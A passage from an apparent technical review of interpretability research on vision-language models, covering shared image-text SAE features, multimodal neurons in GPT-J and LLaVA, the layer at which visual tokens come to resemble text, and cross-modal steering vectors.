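the autoencoder keeps separate entries for images and text. Above the threshold, it uses one entry midway between them. For baseball, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.53. (This can't be compared directly with Dhimoïla and colleagues' $\beta$, because their loss uses rescaled activities.) Whether the concept looks shared then depends on a setting that the researcher chose.

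A very strong penalty can produce features that are active on every input, as Dhimoïla and colleagues found when they set $\beta$ above 0.001. These features make matching pairs more similar and can have modality scores near 0.5, but they carry no information about which caption goes with which picture. The researchers therefore chose the largest $\beta$ that kept the loss of explained variance below 5 percentage points, and saw no such features at that setting.

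They also tested the penalty on artificial data with a known dictionary. When the image and text directions of each concept differed, the autoencoders with and without the penalty recovered the true dictionary about equally well, so the penalty didn't invent shared features. When the directions were the same, the autoencoder without the penalty did much worse. The average similarity between its features' activities and the true ones was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the autoencoder with the penalty, and it learned single-modality features that weren't in the data. This is good evidence that a split between text and image features can be an artefact of the method.

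Using artificial data, Lee and colleagues found a risk that this test doesn't show. When matching directions had a cosine distance of 0.5, strengthening the alignment penalty made matching features agree better but made the autoencoder worse at recovering the true directions. The results are compatible if a weak penalty does little harm and a strong one merges distinct directions.

For real models, where the true dictionary is unknown, Dhimoïla and colleagues removed all single-modality features and tested whether the remaining ones could still match pictures with captions. Their measure of recall barely fell in five of the six models, but it fell by 0.125 in the smaller version of CLIP. Features that are active on every input could not produce this result, because they don't help to tell the right caption from the wrong ones. Kaushik and colleagues' classification results provide similar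 support, since the autoencoder wasn't trained on ImageNet. A stricter control would be to train with shuffled captions and count how many "shared" features still appear.

These controls support the claim that many image features have real counterparts in text, but they provide less evidence about whether the counterparts have the same direction. Lee and colleagues' matched dictionaries are the clearest evidence that features can correspond without sharing a direction, because they work well for retrieval even though each modality keeps its own directions.

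### What a test in a generative model would need

All these results concern embedding models, most of them contrastive. Contrastive training directly rewards similar vectors for matching pictures and captions, whereas a generative VLM learns mainly to predict text. Dhimoïla and colleagues say it's an open question whether their findings hold for generatively trained models. Studies that found features inside LLaVA don't answer it, because they didn't report modality scores with comparable controls.

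A generative model also represents a picture as many vectors, one per visual token, so the modality score depends on how their activations are combined. Suppose a photograph takes up 576 visual tokens, and a bridge feature has an activation of 3 on the 50 tokens that show the bridge, for an average of about 0.26. In a 15-token caption where the feature has an activation of 3 on the word "bridge" and is inactive elsewhere, the average is 0.20, so the modality score is 0.57. If the bridge fills 400 visual tokens, the score rises to 0.91, though the feature responds to the same thing at the same strength. Using totals instead of averages would give 0.98 even for the smaller bridge. Using the strongest activation in each input would give 0.5 in both cases, but would be more sensitive to a single accidental activation.

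Researchers would also have to run the captions without the pictures, because text tokens that follow a picture contain visual information. They would need to repeat the measurement at several layers and with several random seeds, and compare matching pairs with shuffled ones. Even then, a modality score near 0.5 and a high correlation would show only that the feature activates on both pictures and their captions. To test whether the model uses the feature for both, researchers would have to remove it on pictures and on written descriptions.

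## Neurons of text-only language models that respond to images

Developers usually train the language model inside a VLM further on images, so a neuron may respond to a photograph because of that training. Freezing the language model rules this out, because any useful response to an image then has to reuse what the model learned from text. Only the adapter is trained on both images and text, and researchers can keep it very simple.

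### One matrix is enough for captions

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, built a model of this kind, called LiMBeR. They froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters, and connected them with a single matrix trained on about 3 million captioned pictures. A matrix can only rescale and mix the encoder's dimensions, so any real recognition has to happen in the encoder or in GPT-J.

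They compared encoders that had learned different amounts from language. The CIDEr-D score in the table is higher when a caption shares more informative words with human captions.

| Encoder | What it had learned from | CIDEr-D on COCO | Captions naming the right animal | Visual questions, after four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Pictures with category labels | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
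| BEIT | Pictures alone | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50 with random weights | Nothing | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |

With CLIP, the frozen model scored higher on COCO than the 47.5 of a version in which the researchers also tuned the encoder and the language model. So GPT-J needed no new weights to describe pictures. It did much worse with BEIT, whose visual tokens lowered its accuracy on visual questions below the 37.0% it reached without any picture. Labels seem to make the difference, since BEIT's caption score rose to 51.0 after fine-tuning on image classification. The researchers didn't control for the number of visual tokens, which ranged from 2 to 196 across encoders.

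Even when GPT-J named the wrong animal from BEIT's output, its most common wrong answer and the right animal shared on average 62% of their listed properties, such as stripes or claws. Merullo and colleagues conclude that a vision-only encoder passes on coarse visual properties but not the categories that words name.

BEIT is nevertheless the best encoder for studying what GPT-J contributes, because it had never learned from text and GPT-J had never learned from pictures. Only the matrix connecting them, which has about 4.2 million weights, learned from both. The researchers trained it by passing captioning errors back through GPT-J, so it could learn which inputs make GPT-J write "horse", even if those inputs resemble nothing GPT-J computes when it reads about horses.

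### Finding a neuron for horses

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for individual neurons in GPT-J that turn BEIT's visual tokens into words. One example is unit 2019 in layer 14, which detects horses. The researchers describe the COCO captions produced with BEIT as on par with those produced with CLIP, but the CIDEr-D scores of 22.3 for BEIT and 54.9 for CLIP don't support this.

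They first checked whether the matrix already converted images into related words. For each visual token, they found the five nearest entries among GPT-J's input embeddings. These words described the picture no better than the neighbours of random vectors did. For example, tokens from a picture of a snowboarder were close to "vanilla", "Nelson" and "Judicial". On CLIPScore, which measures how well text fits a picture, the words scored 19.17 and the neighbours of random vectors scored 19.22.

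They conclude from this that the translation happens inside GPT-J. That is probably right for words, but Krojer and colleagues' results suggest that nearest input embeddings miss much of what visual tokens represent. The matrix's output must also contain information about the picture, or GPT-J couldn't caption it.

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each. To find the ones that matter for a caption, Schwettmann and colleagues took the first noun $c$ that GPT-J wrote and gave each neuron $k$ an *attribution score* at each image patch:

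$$g_{k,c} = Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

Here $Z_k$ is the neuron's value at that patch, before its activation function, and $y_c$ is the score that GPT-J gives the noun before converting scores to probabilities. The derivative is the rate at which $y_c$ changes with $Z_k$. If the neuron's value is 2 and each extra unit would raise $y_c$ by 0.005, the attribution score is 0.01. The attribution score roughly estimates how much $y_c$ would fall if the neuron's value were zero. One backward pass gives this estimate for every neuron.

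The next step was to find which words each neuron promotes. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, its output weights $\mathbf{w}_k$, to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Applying the logit lens to this vector gives a score for every word. For unit 2019, the top words include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". These words depend only on weights that GPT-J learned from text, so the picture can't have influenced them.

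Many neurons are harder to interpret. Only half of the high-scoring ones had at least seven real English words of three or more letters among their top ten tokens. Unit 15864 in layer 9 promotes fragments such as "lihood" and "Advertisements", yet it ranks among the top 20 entries for five of the seven photographs the paper analyses in most detail. It resembles the features in Claude 3 Sonnet that were active on pictures regardless of content. For the interpretable neurons, the best word lists had an average CLIPScore of 23.4, compared with 21.7 for random pairings of lists and pictures. GPT-J's captions scored 23.6.

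Schwettmann and colleagues also tested whether the neurons respond to the part of the picture that shows the object. They arranged each neuron's activity at the 196 patches in a 14-by-14 grid, enlarged the grid to the size of the picture and kept the strongest region. In all 12 object categories tested, this region matched the human-drawn outline of the object better than the regions from random neurons in the same layers did. On one photograph, the horse neuron's overlap (IoU) with the outlined object was 0.36, while the averaged activity of the top neurons reached 0.68.

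### Removing the neurons

Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also set neurons to zero and had GPT-J caption the pictures again. Zeroing the 6,400 top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the original noun by 80% on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons in the same layers hardly affected it.

Removing 100 top-scoring neurons also changed the caption "a man and his horse" to "the soldiers on the road", whereas removing 6,400 random ones left the original caption unchanged. "A dog with a cat" became "a lion and a zebra" and, after 3,200 removals, "a tiger", so GPT-J still had some information about the kind of thing in that picture.

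This is good evidence that the top-scoring neurons as a group affect the caption, but weaker evidence about the horse neuron itself, because the paper doesn't report silencing it alone. In the paper's detailed examples, even the top neuron's score at a single patch was never much above 0.02. The random neurons are also a weak comparison, since many of them probably contribute little to any caption. Silencing neurons that score highly for some other object would show more clearly whether the effect is specific to horses.

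### Editing neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, looked for similar neurons in LLaVA, whose language model did receive further training on pictures, and in another VLM, InstructBLIP. They scored neurons at the last position before the model writes a word $t$:

$$s_{i,t} = o_i\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_t)$$

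where $o_i$ is the neuron's activity, $\mathbf{w}_i$ its output weights and $\mathbf{v}_t$ the vector for $t$ in the output vocabulary matrix. The score is the neuron's direct contribution to the word and leaves out any effect through later layers. This may be why their neurons are mostly in the higher layers, whereas most of those in GPT-J are in layers 5 to 10.

For a photograph of a snow-covered church, the top neuron in LLaVA promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". Such matches partly reflect the scoring method, which selects neurons whose output weights favour the word. Consistency across pictures is better evidence. Pan and colleagues compared the top 100 neurons for each of five pictures of the same thing. More than 20% of the neurons were common to all five pictures in LLaVA, and usually more than 40% in InstructBLIP.

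They then edited the neurons. For the top few neurons behind a word such as "cat", they changed the output weights to $\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w}+\Delta\mathbf{w}$ by minimising

$$o_i\big(\mathbf{w}'\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{cat}} - \mathbf{w}'\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{clock}}\big) + \beta\,\|\Delta\mathbf{w}\|_2$$

The first term makes the neuron promote "clock" over "cat", and the second, with strength $\beta$, keeps the change small. The edit changed InstructBLIP's caption for one picture from "a white cat sleeping in a tree" to "a white clock sleeping in a tree". An edit can also carry over to other pictures. When the researchers changed "bird" to "cat" in LLaVA using one photograph, the model also called a bird in a second photograph a cat, but its caption for a river without birds stayed the same.

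The sleeping clock suggests that the edit replaced the word but left the rest of what the model had recognised intact, as expected from changing output weights, which determine a neuron's output but not what activates it. Later, *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Fang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) introduced another method for editing VLMs through their neurons, and *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) improved visual question answering by adjusting the activity of several neurons.

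### A concept of a horse or a route to the word

"Multimodal neuron" can mean two things. The horse neuron might represent horses in both modalities, so that it is active when GPT-J reads about a horse or receives a picture of one. Or it might convert visual input into a word, so that a horse in the picture makes "horse" more likely in the caption. A neuron could do this without being active when GPT-J reads about horses.

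The experiments support conversion because they show that certain neurons are active on parts of a picture, that their output weights favour matching words, and that removing many of them changes the caption. Schwettmann and colleagues recorded these neurons only when the input included a picture, never on ordinary text. Pan and colleagues measured activity at text positions, but in captions that followed a picture, so the text tokens already contained visual information.

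There is an indirect argument that the horse neuron also has a function in text. GPT-J learned the neuron's output weights from text alone, and training changes these weights only when the neuron is active. The neuron promotes "horses", so it must have been active during training in passages where such words were likely to come next. These passages need not mention a horse. For example, the neuron might be active after "the jockey climbed onto his", where "horse" is a likely next word, but inactive on the word "horse" itself. Tarng and colleagues found a similar difference in Claude between features that respond to a concept and features that make the model more likely to produce a word.

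An easy test of this would be to run GPT-J on sentences that mention horses, sentences where "horse" is about to appear, and sentences about something else. Silencing the neuron while GPT-J answers written questions about horses would then show whether the neuron also matters for text.

### Categories that the adapter never learned

In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested whether pictures give a frozen language model access only to words from the adapter's training. If so, the model should have trouble with categories missing from that training. They used small Qwen3 models and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They froze both and trained only a two-layer adapter, which is more flexible than LiMBeR's matrix.

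The adapter learned from yes-or-no questions about 1,216 specific categories, such as "Is there a koala in this image?". In the strictest version, the training data contained no questions about 53 broader categories, such as "animal" or "bird". The researchers then asked about these categories in new pictures. They scored the answers with macro F1, which averages the scores for "yes" and "no", so a model that always gives the more common answer does badly.

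The models did better than a baseline that always gave the more common answer. With the largest language model, Qwen3-8B, macro F1 was 78.4, compared with 39.2 for the baseline. Smaller models with random weights instead of text-trained ones were close to chance. What a language model learned from text, such as that crows are birds, can therefore help it answer questions about pictures. Using SigLIP, an encoder that had learned from text, made no significant difference.

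Xu and colleagues next shuffled the labels on the training pictures. In one condition, they shuffled labels within a broad category, so pictures of penguins were labelled "crow". In the other, they shuffled them across categories, so kayaks were labelled "crow" and hummus "cardinal". If the model simply recognised a "crow" and applied the rule that crows are birds, it should call the kayak a bird.

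| Training labels (Qwen3-8B) | Macro F1 on the broader categories |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within categories | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | 50.0 |
| Always the more common answer | 39.2 |

Shuffling within categories did not hurt performance, but shuffling across them removed most of the benefit. The score of 50.0 is above the baseline but consistent with guessing, because answering at random would score about 49 if roughly two-thirds of the questions had the same answer.

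So the adapter does more than turn a picture into a substitute for the word "crow" and everything the language model has learned about crows. The members of a category also have to look alike. The researchers measured this *visual coherence* as the average cosine similarity between the DINOv2 vectors of a category's pictures. It was 0.27 with the correct labels and 0.12 after shuffling across categories. Broader categories with higher coherence had higher scores, but how well the language model had learned a category from text didn't predict its score.

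Coherence might be enough without the right pictures, but the evidence is inconclusive. In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped whole categories, so that the labels for birds went with pictures of school supplies. Macro F1 was 51.5, not significantly different from the 57.5 for the correct labels. Random answers would score about 50 here too, so the experiment can't establish that a frozen model will accept any group of similar-looking things as birds.

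## The depth at which visual tokens come to resemble text

A frozen language model trained on text may work on images because visual tokens resemble the vectors it computes for words. Several groups have looked for the layer at which this resemblance begins. One found it about two-thirds of the way through the network, and another found it at the input. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups compared visual tokens with different text vectors.

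### What to compare a visual token with

The simplest approach is to compare visual tokens with the model's *input embeddings*, the vectors it looks up for the tokens in its vocabulary, as Schwettmann and colleagues did with GPT-J. But each token has only one input embedding, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about money.

The logit lens uses the output vocabulary matrix instead, so it works best near the last layer. It also tends to give the word that the model would predict next, not the one at the current position. For one visual token in a picture that contained writing, Krojer and colleagues found that the closest match among words in context was "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato".

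Researchers can also compare visual tokens with text by passing them through an SAE trained on text at the same layer and measuring how well it reconstructs them. If the reconstruction is accurate and uses few features, the visual token is made of roughly the same features as text at that layer.

Krojer and colleagues' own method, LatentLens, compares visual tokens with words in context. They ran 2.99 million short descriptions, such as "multiple cows standing in a field", through each language model and stored the vectors from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary token at each layer. They searched all eight layers for the stored vectors closest to a visual token, so a visual token at the input can match a word's vector from a middle layer.

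The percentages in the table are Krojer and colleagues' averages over 15 VLMs.

| Comparison | Text vectors | Where the text vectors come from | Visual tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | One per vocabulary token | Before the first layer | 32% |
| Logit lens | One per vocabulary token | The output vocabulary matrix | 24% |
| Text-trained SAE | Learned features | Usually the visual token's own layer | Not tested |
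| Words in context | Up to 20 per vocabulary token and layer | Any of eight layers | 68% |

A visual token can contain information that the logit lens doesn't reveal. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes late-layer visual tokens that the logit lens decoded as commas, "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component that these tokens shared with text in general, the lens decoded the same patches as words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

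Krojer and colleagues also tried the *tuned lens*, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the output matrix. It did worse than the plain logit lens on three of the four models they tested and beat it by less than two percentage points on the fourth.

### Early results from the logit lens and cosine similarity

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, gave frozen language models pictures, video, sound and text. They averaged the vectors for a picture and those for its caption, then took the cosine similarity of the two averages. Text and images occupied separate narrow cones, meaning that vectors pointed in similar directions within each modality but not across the two. In the residual stream of Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the similarity between text and other modalities was only about 0.1.

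The similarity between image and text vectors rose with depth. It was much higher inside each layer, before the layer adds its result to the residual stream, and reached 0.45 there, with the highest values just after attention. Shukor and Cord conclude that each layer moves the cones of image and text vectors a little closer together, while the residual stream keeps them apart. But the rise alone doesn't show that a picture approaches its own caption, because an average over a whole picture can also become more similar to text when all pictures move towards all captions.

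They also compared which weights each modality relies on. For each dataset, they scored weights by combining each weight's size with the strength of its input, then kept the highest-scoring ones. The weights kept for one set of questions about pictures and those kept for captions without pictures had an overlap (IoU) of 0.65. Two random selections would have an overlap of 0.54 if each kept 70% of the weights, or 0.33 if each kept half. A weight's size is also the same for every modality, which raises the overlap further. In a better test, the researchers ran a model on one modality with only the weights selected for another. Performance generally fell only slightly, at least with 30% of the weights removed.

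*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to individual visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was trained on pictures. Using 170 photographs with large objects, it measured what share of the object's patches gave the object's name. The share averaged 23.7% at the best layer, which was on average layer 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, it was only 6.5%, again at a late layer. Both percentages are somewhat inflated because the paper chose the best layer separately for each picture.

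Some patches gave words more specific than the object's name, such as the beginning of "diamond" for a patterned sweater. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) reports a similar progression for a plate, whose visual tokens gave nothing informative in early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. The visual tokens can't attend to the question, which comes after them in the sequence, so these words depend only on the picture.

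Neo and colleagues also tested in which layers LLaVA uses the object's visual tokens. They stopped the last position before the answer from attending to the object's patches and their neighbours, in ten layers at a time. Doing this in layers 1 to 10 had no effect on accuracy, but in layers 15 to 24 it reduced accuracy to 82% of its normal level. So the model draws much of the information it uses from these tokens fairly late, around the depth where they start to produce readable words. A natural interpretation was that the early layers translate the picture into a text-like form, which the later layers then use.

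### A text dictionary at every layer

The logit lens can't test this idea properly because it compares activations only with the output vocabulary, and even text looks unreadable that way in early layers. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided this problem by using a dictionary for each layer. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and trained only a linear adapter. Because Gemma was frozen, they could use Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs that other researchers had trained on Gemma's text activations.

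Let $\mathbf{v}^i_\ell$ be visual token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and let $\mathrm{SAE}_\ell$ stand for encoding and then decoding a vector with that layer's dictionary of $F$ features. The researchers measured the reconstruction error and the share of the dictionary in use:

$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\mathbf{v}^i_\ell - \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(\mathbf{v}^i_\ell)\big\|_2^2, \qquad S_\ell = \frac{1}{F}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\text{number of active features on }\mathbf{v}^i_\ell\big)$$

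where $N$ is the number of visual tokens. If text features suit the visual tokens, both numbers should be about as low as they are for text. As a baseline, the researchers ran Gemma on written examples in which the answer replaced the picture.

Venhoff and colleagues also tested whether the active features match what is in the picture, since low error and few active features don't show this. For each of 1,000 pictures, they took the three most active features across all the visual tokens and had GPT-4o judge whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. They first removed features active on more than 5% of the pictures, or on more than 0.5% of the text used to write the descriptions, to exclude those that respond to almost any picture and would otherwise dominate the ranking.

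All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the visual tokens were hard to reconstruct and activated many text features, and the strongest features rarely described the image. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that these layers are fundamentally misaligned with the vision encoder's output, and suggest looking for ways to align the two earlier.

The reconstruction error may exaggerate the early mismatch, because its formula doesn't correct for vector length. If an SAE leaves 20% of a vector's squared length unexplained, the error is 20 for a vector of length 10 and 2,000 for one of length 100, though the fit is equally good. Shukor and Cord found that visual tokens in frozen models have much longer vectors than text tokens. An offset common to all visual tokens could also make reconstruction worse, as it may have done in Chameleon. Neither problem directly affects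 the matches between descriptions and pictures, so those matches are the strongest evidence for a late change.

### Visual tokens compared with words in context

Krojer and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They joined three frozen language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B) to three frozen vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), and trained an adapter on detailed captions for each of the nine pairs. In almost all pairs, between 60% and 85% of visual tokens were interpretable at every layer they tested, including the input.

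The results of the other comparisons depended much more on the layer and the model. The logit lens gave less than 25% in the early layers of every pair, but 60% to 80% in the late layers of the pairs with OLMo. Comparing with input embeddings gave 34% to 62% for OLMo from the input onward, and under 20% for Qwen2.

These percentages depend on a generous definition of "interpretable". GPT-5 was given the picture, the region around the visual token and the five closest words, and it counted the token as interpretable if at least one word was related to the region or to something elsewhere in the picture. Even the word "background" could count. On average, though, most of the related words named something visible in the region itself.

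To check GPT-5's judgments, Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it on 84.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.68. That is reasonably good, although the people who checked the judgments had also designed the method.

After only 100 training steps, about 12% of the visual tokens produced by the adapter between CLIP and OLMo were interpretable, which gives an estimate of the chance level. By the end of training, 71% were, so a lenient judge can't explain most of the result.

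The share of visual tokens that count as resembling text depends heavily on how strict the definition is. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared visual tokens inside objects with input embeddings, and counted a token only if the object's exact label was among the five closest words. About 2% of tokens passed at the input and about 10% after layer 7. A patch of a truck whose five closest words include "wheel" but not "truck" would fail this test but could easily pass Krojer and colleagues'.

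DINOv2 was trained without text, but its visual tokens were about as interpretable as those from CLIP or SigLIP. With Llama-3, 77% of its tokens were interpretable, compared with 62% of SigLIP's. So the resemblance to text doesn't require an encoder trained on language, though it does seem to depend on training the adapter with language. When Krojer and colleagues trained an adapter only to identify whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points, and most of the remaining matches were generic words such as "upper" and "background".

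A linear adapter did as well as the usual three-layer one, at least for CLIP and OLMo. Repeating the training with a different random seed also left the total almost unchanged, but only about half of the five closest words stayed the same. The words are therefore only a rough guide to a token's content.

Results for VLMs from other developers were less uniform:

| Model | Interpretable visual tokens, average over layers |
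|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% |

The last two models scored about half as much as the smaller models from the same families. Size alone can't explain this, because the largest model in the table did well. Krojer and colleagues leave the question open. The 68% average over 15 models depends heavily on the nine pairs the researchers trained themselves.

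### Why early layers can look mismatched

Krojer and colleagues recorded which layer each visual token's closest stored words came from. With OLMo and SigLIP, visual tokens at the input were mostly closest to words from layer 8. They were closest to words from their own layer only from about layer 8 onward. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, visual tokens at every depth were closest to words from layer 16. The researchers call this early match with text from later layers the *Mid-Layer Leap*.

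In these frozen models, visual tokens also change little before the middle layers. Until then, their cosine similarity with their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8, while for text tokens it was often below 0.4 by layer 4. The vision encoder has already combined information from across the image, whereas a word's input vector contains nothing from the rest of its sentence.

Visual tokens change so little partly because their vectors are long. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, and an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a vector of length 100 by about 3 degrees and a vector of length 5 by 45 degrees. Fan and colleagues tested this by shrinking visual tokens to a hundredth of their length before they entered the language model. The tokens then changed about as much as text does, but the model understood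 pictures less well. Since the model rescales vectors before each operation, the first layer would have received nearly the same input as before. The damage probably came from the early layers' updates, which were now large enough relative to the visual tokens to obscure the image information.

Together, these findings could reconcile the two studies. A visual token enters the network already resembling text from the middle layers and changes little, while the representations of words become more like it. Venhoff and colleagues compared each visual token with text features from the same layer, so they would find a mismatch in early layers and a match later even if the visual token hardly changed. The logit lens would likewise fail in early layers because it compares visual tokens with vectors suited to the output.

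The studies also use different standards for a match. In two of Krojer and colleagues' pairs, the similarities between visual tokens at layer 16 and their closest stored words clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and around 0.35 to 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.4 can be enough to make the right word the closest of millions of vectors, but a vector in that word's direction can account for only $0.4^2 = 16\%$ of the visual token's squared length. An SAE can combine many features to capture more, but it has to reconstruct the whole vector, including whatever doesn't resemble text, so a visual token can be hard to reconstruct even when its closest words are sensible.

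This account fits the failures of the SAEs and the logit lens at early layers, but none of these studies tested it directly. One test would be to apply the SAE from a middle layer of Gemma to visual tokens from early layers. If the account is right, more of the active features should describe the picture than with the SAE from the tokens' own layer. Researchers could also restrict LatentLens to stored words from the visual token's own layer and check whether tokens from early layers become less interpretable. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may come from their different language models, adapters and judges rather than from the layers they compared.

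The depths don't match well either. Layer 18 of 26 is 69% of the way through Gemma, while layer 8 is only a quarter of the way through OLMo and layer 16 is a little over halfway through Qwen2. If visual tokens start to resemble text in the middle layers, the SAEs in Gemma should arguably have shown a match at an earlier layer. The stricter standard might explain why they didn't, or Gemma might differ from the other models.

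The account also doesn't explain a result from partway through training. After 1,000 steps with CLIP and OLMo, 67% of visual tokens were interpretable in the first two layers tested but only 17% in the deeper ones. By 6,000 steps, the figure was 75% in both. If visual tokens kept the direction they entered with, the early and deep layers should have improved together. Perhaps the adapter first learns the right directions and only later learns to make vectors that keep those directions through the layers' updates, but Krojer and colleagues didn't test this.

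### When the language model has learned from pictures

The claim that visual tokens barely change depends on a frozen language model, which most VLMs in use don't have. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Krojer and colleagues found that the similarity between visual tokens and their input vectors fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the network. The early match with later text was still there but smaller. Visual tokens at the input were closest to words from layer 4, and from layer 1 onward they were closest to words from about their own layer. The other five models from outside developers also showed an early match with later layers, so the match doesn't depend on a frozen language model.

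In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder, the adapter and the language model together. They compared the layers using CKA, a measure based on the pattern of similarities among all the tokens of an example. Visual tokens changed smoothly through the network, mostly in the later layers, whereas text tokens changed most in the early ones.

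CKA and cosine similarity can differ widely for the same tokens. If a layer rotated all the tokens together by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity between each token's vectors before and after the layer would be 0, but CKA would still be 1 because the tokens would keep the same relations to each other. Cosine similarity can therefore be low even when the layers have moved all of the picture's content together to a different part of the space without reorganising it.

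The smooth change also depends on how the image enters the model. Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained other models that supply image information to each layer through a separate adapter, instead of putting visual tokens in the sequence. In those models, the visual representations changed abruptly from layer to layer. No visual tokens pass through the network, so it doesn't really make sense to ask at what depth they come to resemble text.

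### Whether the model uses the resemblance

Neither Venhoff and colleagues nor Krojer and colleagues changed visual tokens to see how the model's answers would change. When a reviewer asked Krojer and colleagues how they knew that the closest words influenced the model, they replied that they didn't know. They had tried removing either the more interpretable or the less interpretable tokens before the model wrote a caption, but considered the results too preliminary to publish.

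The words that the logit lens gives for visual tokens need cautious interpretation, because they can evidently be a by-product of the language model's processing. Neo and colleagues found that, for some background patches in a photograph of apples, the logit lens gave numbers that might have been a count of the apples. When they replaced those tokens with an average visual token, the model's description didn't change and the logit lens still gave the numbers.

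Interpretability also didn't predict how well Krojer and colleagues' models described pictures. On a scale from 1 to 10, captions from the models with DINOv2 averaged 4.4, against 6.8 for those with CLIP or SigLIP, although their visual tokens were about equally interpretable. Shukor and Cord, however, found that models with more similar text and visual tokens tended to do better on several benchmarks and to invent fewer objects. But they compared versions of LLaVA-1.5 and checkpoints from its training, so a better adapter could explain both the greater similarity and the better performance.

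Fan and colleagues came closer to testing whether visual tokens need the early layers. They retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that visual tokens entered the language model after those layers.

| Layer where visual tokens enter | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Normal input | 52.7 |
| 4 | 53.2 |
| 5 | 53.3 |
| 6 | 52.9 |
| 8 | 51.9 |
| 10 | 51.3 |

Skipping the first few layers did no harm, as one would expect if visual tokens arrive in a form that suits later layers. But retraining may have adapted the tokens to their new entry point, so the result doesn't show that they arrive in that form in the original model. The experiment also tested only where the model can accept visual tokens, not whether their resemblance to particular words affects its answers. Causal evidence for such an effect requires interventions, such as adding text-derived steering vectors to visual tokens, or *back-patching*,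 which copies visual representations from late layers into earlier ones.

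## Steering vectors carried between text and images

A visual token's representation can be close to that of the word "horse" even if no later layer uses the similarity. Steering can test whether later layers use it. A researcher finds a direction in text and adds it to visual tokens. If the model's answer changes as the direction's meaning predicts, later parts of the model must respond to that direction at visual tokens as well as at text tokens.

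Successful transfer doesn't imply that the model processes text and images with a common circuit, as the toy model with a two-number residual stream illustrates. It also doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it processes real pictures, because strong steering can move activations well outside their normal range.

### Making a vector and moving it

The usual recipe starts with *minimal pairs*, inputs that differ in only one respect. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used 100 pairs of sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". At each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the residual-stream vector of the sad sentence from that of the happy one, averaged the differences and rescaled the result to length 1:

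$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{h}^{+}_{i,\ell}-\mathbf{h}^{-}_{i,\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{v}}_\ell = \frac{\mathbf{v}_\ell}{\|\mathbf{v}_\ell\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^{+}_{i,\ell}$ and $\mathbf{h}^{-}_{i,\ell}$ are the vectors for the two members of pair $i$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. To steer, they added the result to the model's activations with a strength $\alpha$:

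$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_\ell$$

In a transfer test, $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ belongs to a token of the other modality. The subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair have in common, including the chef and any constant offset that all text tokens share. A vector from text can therefore work on images even in a model with a large modality gap.

### Text vectors in models that read pictures

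In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering vectors from a text-only language model still work in a vision-language model built from it.

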